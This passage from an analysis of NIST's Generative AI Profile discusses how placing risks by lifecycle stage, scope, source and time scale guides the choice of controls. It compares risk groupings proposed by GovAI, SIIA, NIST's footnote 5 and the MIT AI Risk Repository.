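These placements are judgements about particular systems. They depend on characteristics that NIST lists, including architecture and use case, so changing the hospital's system could change how its risks are placed.

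If the hospital adopted a system that linked each sentence of a summary to the relevant passage in the record, clinicians could check the summary more easily, and less of the risk would come from their interaction with the system. Training can also change where a risk is placed, as Bone and colleagues found when they compared models before and after post-training.

If the hospital fine-tuned the model on its own patient records, a new privacy risk would arise in development, because the model might later reproduce parts of those records. Without fine-tuning, patient data would reach the model only in operation. Running a model with published weights on the hospital's own computers could keep the records in the building, but the hospital would then have to maintain safeguards that a supplier might otherwise provide.

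The use case can change a risk's placement most. If the hospital sent summaries straight to patients, no clinician would catch any of the 50 monthly errors. If it used the same model to write bedtime stories for the children's ward, the model would be meant to make up events. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that organisations can reuse what they already know about a model's risks when they adopt it for another use, but they still have to assess that use and its context.

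## Grouping risks and choosing mitigations from their placement

A risk's placement is only worth recording if it affects what an organisation does about the risk. NIST directly links the dimensions to the choice of controls only once, when it says that mitigations for model or system risks may differ from those for use-case or ecosystem risks. It also suggests tailoring how risks are measured and allocating resources by the severity and likelihood of harm, "including where and how these risks manifest". A placement covers where and how a risk manifests, but not its severity or likelihood.

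### From a placement to a control

A risk's scope mostly determines who can act on it. A hospital can test its own record summariser and train its own clinicians, but one employer can't end a hiring monoculture. It could buy a model its competitors don't use, if it knew which ones they used. But Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. The employer can also ask its supplier how many rival employers are customers, or raise the problem with a trade body or regulator.

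Scope and time scale also affect what an organisation can measure. In an appendix on testing before deployment, NIST says that gaps in current methods make it hard to estimate "ecosystem-level or longitudinal risks" precisely. A good test result before release is therefore weak evidence about a risk that the assessor has placed at the ecosystem level or over an extended period. NIST suggests that organisations document the risks they cannot measure quantitatively and explain why they can't. This is better than giving those risks a low score, which would imply that someone had assessed them.

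Knowing the source of a risk helps with budgeting. In the invented hospital, the model makes 50 material errors a month, and clinicians miss half of them. Suppose a better model would cost an extra $3,000 a month and reduce the errors to 30, while more checking time would cost $6,000 a month and let clinicians catch 80% of errors. The better model alone would cut uncaught errors from 25 to 15, at $300 for each one avoided. The extra checking alone would cut them to 10, at $400 each.

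Doing both would leave six uncaught errors, so whichever measure the hospital added second would cost much more per error avoided, at $667 for the checking or $750 for the model. An assessor who had recorded only the model as the source would probably not have compared the two. These figures also give every error equal weight, although a missing allergy could matter more than any number of wrong dates.

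### Using the action tables

In Section 3 of the Profile, NIST arranges its suggested actions by AI RMF subcategory. It tags each action with the risks it addresses and ends each table with a list of "AI Actor Tasks", such as AI Development or Operation and Monitoring. It does not tag actions by the four dimensions, although it says implementation will vary with lifecycle stage, among other things.

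The actor tasks give a rough idea of the stage, since several share their names with stages. But they apply to a whole table of actions, and some are very broad. "Governance and Oversight", for example, covers organisations that design, develop or deploy AI. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, criticised this in its comments on the draft. It pointed out that a company deploying somebody else's model could not document the model's data sources, and that a system's designers could not monitor what happens downstream. In the final text, NIST kept the task lists and left organisations to decide which actions apply to them.

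A reader who searches by risk tag alone can miss relevant actions. In GV-1.7-002, the action on decommissioning, NIST asks organisations to consider data retention, leaks after decommissioning and users' emotional entanglement with the system. NIST tags this action Human-AI Configuration, Information Security, and Value Chain and Component Integration. A privacy officer worried about patients' conversations on a former supplier's servers would miss it by searching for "Data Privacy", but would find it after recording the stage as decommissioning. The officer would still need to add who holds the data, how long the contract lets them keep it and who will confirm its deletion.

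Another action, MG-3.2-005, recommends filters against "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Its four risk tags don't include Confabulation, despite the word "false". The user must work out whether a filter could address the source of the risk. A filter may block a sexual image because the problem is visible in the output. It is much less likely to detect that a summary has left out a patient's allergy, unless it can compare the summary with the record. The user also needs to know who can run the filter, which depends partly on whether the model's weights are public.

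GV-1.3-005 suggests keeping a hierarchy of risks, possibly with special risk levels for algorithmic monoculture, but NIST doesn't define those levels. An employer would have to choose its own measure, such as the share of local vacancies that use the same screening model, and find someone who can supply the figure. If the employer records the scope as "ecosystem", it will at least know that its own audit won't be enough.

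The tags also have some inconsistencies. One action has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the twelve risks. Only four actions have the Environmental tag, compared with dozens for Information Integrity. All four are in the Measure function, so an organisation that wants to reduce its energy use, not just measure it, will need other guidance.

To decide who should carry out an action, users can follow a principle from the University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It advises organisations to take responsibility for tasks where they have enough information, access or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the value chain. By that rule, the model's developer would examine the training data and the hospital would monitor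 how clinicians use the summaries.

### Ways to group the twelve risks

An organisation with a long risk register may also want to group its risks, for instance so that each team can handle one group. NIST asked for ideas on how to group risks when it published the draft. Six GovAI researchers, writing in a personal capacity, answered that groups should above all make risks easier to mitigate. They offered three groupings because they thought different users would need different ones.

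Their lifecycle grouping orders the risks by when organisations can act on them. It has one group for design, training and testing, another for deployment and use, and a third for longer-term deployment and diffusion. A developer could use it to plan work before and after release. But the third group is based as much on time scale as on stage, and each risk appears in only one group. Data Privacy is listed under design, training and testing, even though a chatbot can reveal someone's address years later.

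The "AI triad" groups risks by the inputs to training: data, algorithms and compute. The GovAI researchers thought this grouping might suit a company that provides computing power. It would be less useful to most others, because the compute group contains only Environmental Impacts and no group covers human behaviour. Information Integrity, for instance, comes under algorithms, although a disinformation campaign also needs people to run it.

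Grouping by actor separates malicious users, non-malicious users and "AI ecosystem actors". This helps match controls to people, since training may help a careless user but won't stop a fraudster.

SIIA wanted NIST to organise the risks by the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as "Safe" and "Privacy-Enhanced". It assigned eleven of the twelve risks to these characteristics and suggested treating environmental risk separately. The characteristics already apply to every kind of AI, so an organisation could use one vocabulary for all its AI systems. SIIA also argued that NIST would not have to keep revising the categories as research and law changed, and that a shared scheme would make it easier to work with other governments.

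The final text contains something like this in the lines that end the twelve subsections, where NIST assigns two characteristics even to Environmental Impacts. (NIST's introduction to the list wrongly refers readers to Section 3 and Appendix B for them.) But the characteristics are a poor way to group the risks, because ten of the twelve are labeled "Safe" and Value Chain and Component Integration has all seven labels. They describe which qualities a system might lose, which is useful for explaining a risk to colleagues, but they don't narrow down where to intervene.

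SIIA may have had more influence on another passage. It asked NIST to begin with the features of a system that affect its risks, including architecture, training mechanism, training libraries, applications and how openly the developer shares the model. NIST's final list of characteristics that shift a risk includes all of these. "Training libraries" is an unusual item, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. But NIST doesn't credit the list to anyone, and other commenters may have suggested the same features. NIST also didn't tailor the actions to different types of system, as SIIA had proposed.

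### Footnote 5

NIST did not group the twelve risks in the main text. In footnote 5, it offers "one possible way" to do so, derived partly from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the UK published in May 2024. The groups are technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks. They correspond roughly to the actor groups that the GovAI researchers proposed, if technical risks are paired with non-malicious users:

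| Risk | Group in footnote 5 | Group by actor |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation; Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content; Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Technical | Non-malicious users |
| CBRN Information or Capabilities; Information Integrity; Information Security; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Misuse | Malicious users |
| Environmental Impacts | Ecosystem | Ecosystem actors |
| Data Privacy | All three | Non-malicious users |
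| Human-AI Configuration | Misuse | Non-malicious users |
| Intellectual Property | Ecosystem | Malicious users |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Technical | Ecosystem actors |

Eight of the twelve risks fall in the same group under footnote 5 and the actor grouping. The other four differ mainly because footnote 5 groups risks by the kind of problem, while the actor grouping is based on who contributes to it. If a supplier sells a model trained on badly cleaned data, the fault is technical but the supplier is an ecosystem actor. Somebody might also deliberately use a model to copy an illustrator's style or works, and thousands of such users could affect the whole market for illustration.

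The placement of Human-AI Configuration is harder to explain. NIST calls its group "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)", which seems to equate misuse with malice. A doctor who trusts a summary too much may be misusing the system, but not maliciously. The four dimensions fit this case better because they include interaction between people and the system as a separate source of risk.

Data Privacy reasonably appears in all three of footnote 5's groups. A model can reproduce personal data from its training, a stalker can use the model to work out where someone lives, and widespread collection of personal data can affect people who never use the model. NIST notes that some risks cut across the groups. But if each group had its own team, all three teams would be responsible for Data Privacy, and each might assume that another was handling it. The assessor would do better to assign each privacy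 event separately.

A deeper problem with footnote 5 is that a risk can easily belong to two of its groups, because "technical" and "misuse" describe a risk's source while "ecosystem" describes its scope. Disinformation that damages trust in public institutions is both misuse and an ecosystem risk, yet the footnote lists Information Integrity only under misuse. It lists Harmful Bias and Homogenization only as technical, although algorithmic monoculture is one of NIST's own examples of an ecosystem risk. Anyone who sorted a risk register by footnote 5 and then looked only at the ecosystem group would miss the risk from the ten employers that use the same recruitment software.

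The three groups are still useful for a short presentation to a board or for dividing up guidance. For example, NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, covers biological weapons and synthetic sexual images of children but not bias or hallucination, for which it refers readers to the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile. When choosing controls, the assessor should keep source and scope in separate columns.

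### GovAI's criticisms of the list

The GovAI researchers also criticised the draft's list of risks, partly because some categories overlapped. They said that both "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" and "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" covered unwanted content, which makes it difficult to hold one person accountable for each risk. NIST later moved hateful content into the second category, which helped a little. The four dimensions don't remove overlap, since a risk can have several positions on each, but they do encourage an assessor to break a broad category into events that can each have one owner.

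The researchers made a similar point about Human-AI Configuration, which in the draft included both people's aversion to automation and models' ability to deceive. These need completely different controls. Trying to place the category would probably expose the problem, because an assessor would struggle to find a single source for all of it.

Another criticism was that NIST had listed "risk drivers" as risks. Badly cleaned data from a supplier, for example, makes other harms more likely but doesn't hurt anyone by itself. NIST kept Value Chain and Component Integration on the final list, so an organisation could count the same problem twice, once as a supplier risk and once as the resulting biased decision. To avoid this, the assessor can use the source dimension to record the biased decision as the risk and the supplier's data as its source, then keep a separate list of suppliers for the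 procurement team.

The GovAI researchers wanted NIST to specify how far ahead its list of risks was meant to cover, for example 12 or 24 months. None of the dimensions specifies this. The time scale describes how quickly a risk unfolds, so an abrupt cyberattack could still be three years away, while a slow loss of trust may have begun already. An organisation therefore needs to choose its own planning horizon and record it beside the time scale.

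The researchers also proposed six additional risks, including job losses from automation and the collective failure of many systems that use the same model. Neither became a separate entry in the final list, though NIST's examples of ecosystem scope cover both. Job losses therefore have a clear scope but no obvious match among the twelve risks, so the action tables have no tag for them. An employer worried about job losses would have to add its own entry.

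### The MIT AI Risk Repository

NIST's list is one of many. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They found 43 of the documents through a systematic search that began with 17,288 articles, and experts recommended the other 31. They then adapted existing classification schemes to fit these risks.

One of the resulting schemes, the Causal Taxonomy, asks three things about each risk:

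- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause it?
- Intent: was it an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: did it occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of the risks (86%) this way. Most of the rest lacked enough information or didn't meet their definition of a risk. A separate Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by their effects in seven areas, such as misinformation, much as NIST's twelve names do.

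In MIT's Causal Taxonomy, entity is close to NIST's source of risk, and timing is a simpler version of lifecycle stage. The taxonomy handles intent better, since NIST puts adversarial and non-adversarial behaviour under the same source. But it has no equivalent of scope or time scale, so it can't distinguish one biased hiring system from a monoculture in which many employers rely on the same system.

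The MIT scheme is also better suited to counting risks, and NIST's to describing one system in detail. The MIT researchers gave each risk exactly one answer per question, so there are only 27 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3), and they can count how many risks fall into each. NIST allows several answers per question. With five stages, three levels of scope, three broad sources and two time scales, an assessor could choose any of 4,557 placements (31 × 7 × 7 × 3), so two assessors are unlikely to produce registers that anyone can compare by counting.

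Giving each risk a single answer also has a drawback. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. About 21% of the classified risks went into the "other" category for entity, which combines these interactions with cases where the cause was unclear. A hospital's uncaught errors would probably fall into this category, and that classification would give the hospital little help.

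Another analysis, on the MIT AI Risk Repository's website, looked at how laws and other governance documents treat the AI lifecycle. The researchers used a language model to classify documents from AGORA, a collection maintained by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The documents mentioned risks most often in connection with deployment, operation and monitoring, and less often with collecting and processing data. The researchers concluded that governance tends to favour controls late in the lifecycle over early ones.

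This finding could partly reflect the habit of recording a risk at the stage where it does harm. For example, a law that mentions bias in operation may still require checks on training data. The analysis also used the OECD's six stages, which end with operation and monitoring, so it couldn't show whether governments neglect decommissioning. The finding is still a good reason to recheck a register that lists every risk as arising in operation.

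### Use of the four dimensions since 2024

Later guidance has drawn on the Profile but made little use of its four dimensions. Barrett and colleagues added actions from the Profile to the January 2025 version of their Berkeley profile, but they organise their risk topics by foreseeable impacts, factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic, and the characteristics of trustworthy AI. These categories partly overlap with the Profile's dimensions, since the impacts range from individuals to society and the severe harm factors include correlated failures. However, an impact on society isn't quite the same as ecosystem scope, because one widely used system could cause it.

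NIST's own recent work follows other schemes. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues from December 2025, divides AI cybersecurity into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It adapts NIST's cybersecurity framework, so there was less reason for it to follow the Generative AI Profile.

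The planned profile for critical infrastructure is more closely related, because it will adapt the AI RMF. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) bases its proposal on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and refers repeatedly to the lifecycle, but it doesn't mention the four dimensions. The note is two pages long and invites suggestions, so the finished profile could differ.

Lifecycle stage also appears in the draft on attacks against machine-learning systems that NIST issued in November. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) combines the stage of an attack with the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These additions make sense for a security team, which needs to know whether an attacker can alter the training data or only type prompts, but they would be of little use for a hospital's accidental errors.

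Lifecycle stage is the dimension that colleagues and suppliers are most likely to recognise from other guidance, so an organisation that shares its risk register should attach definitions of scope, source and time scale.
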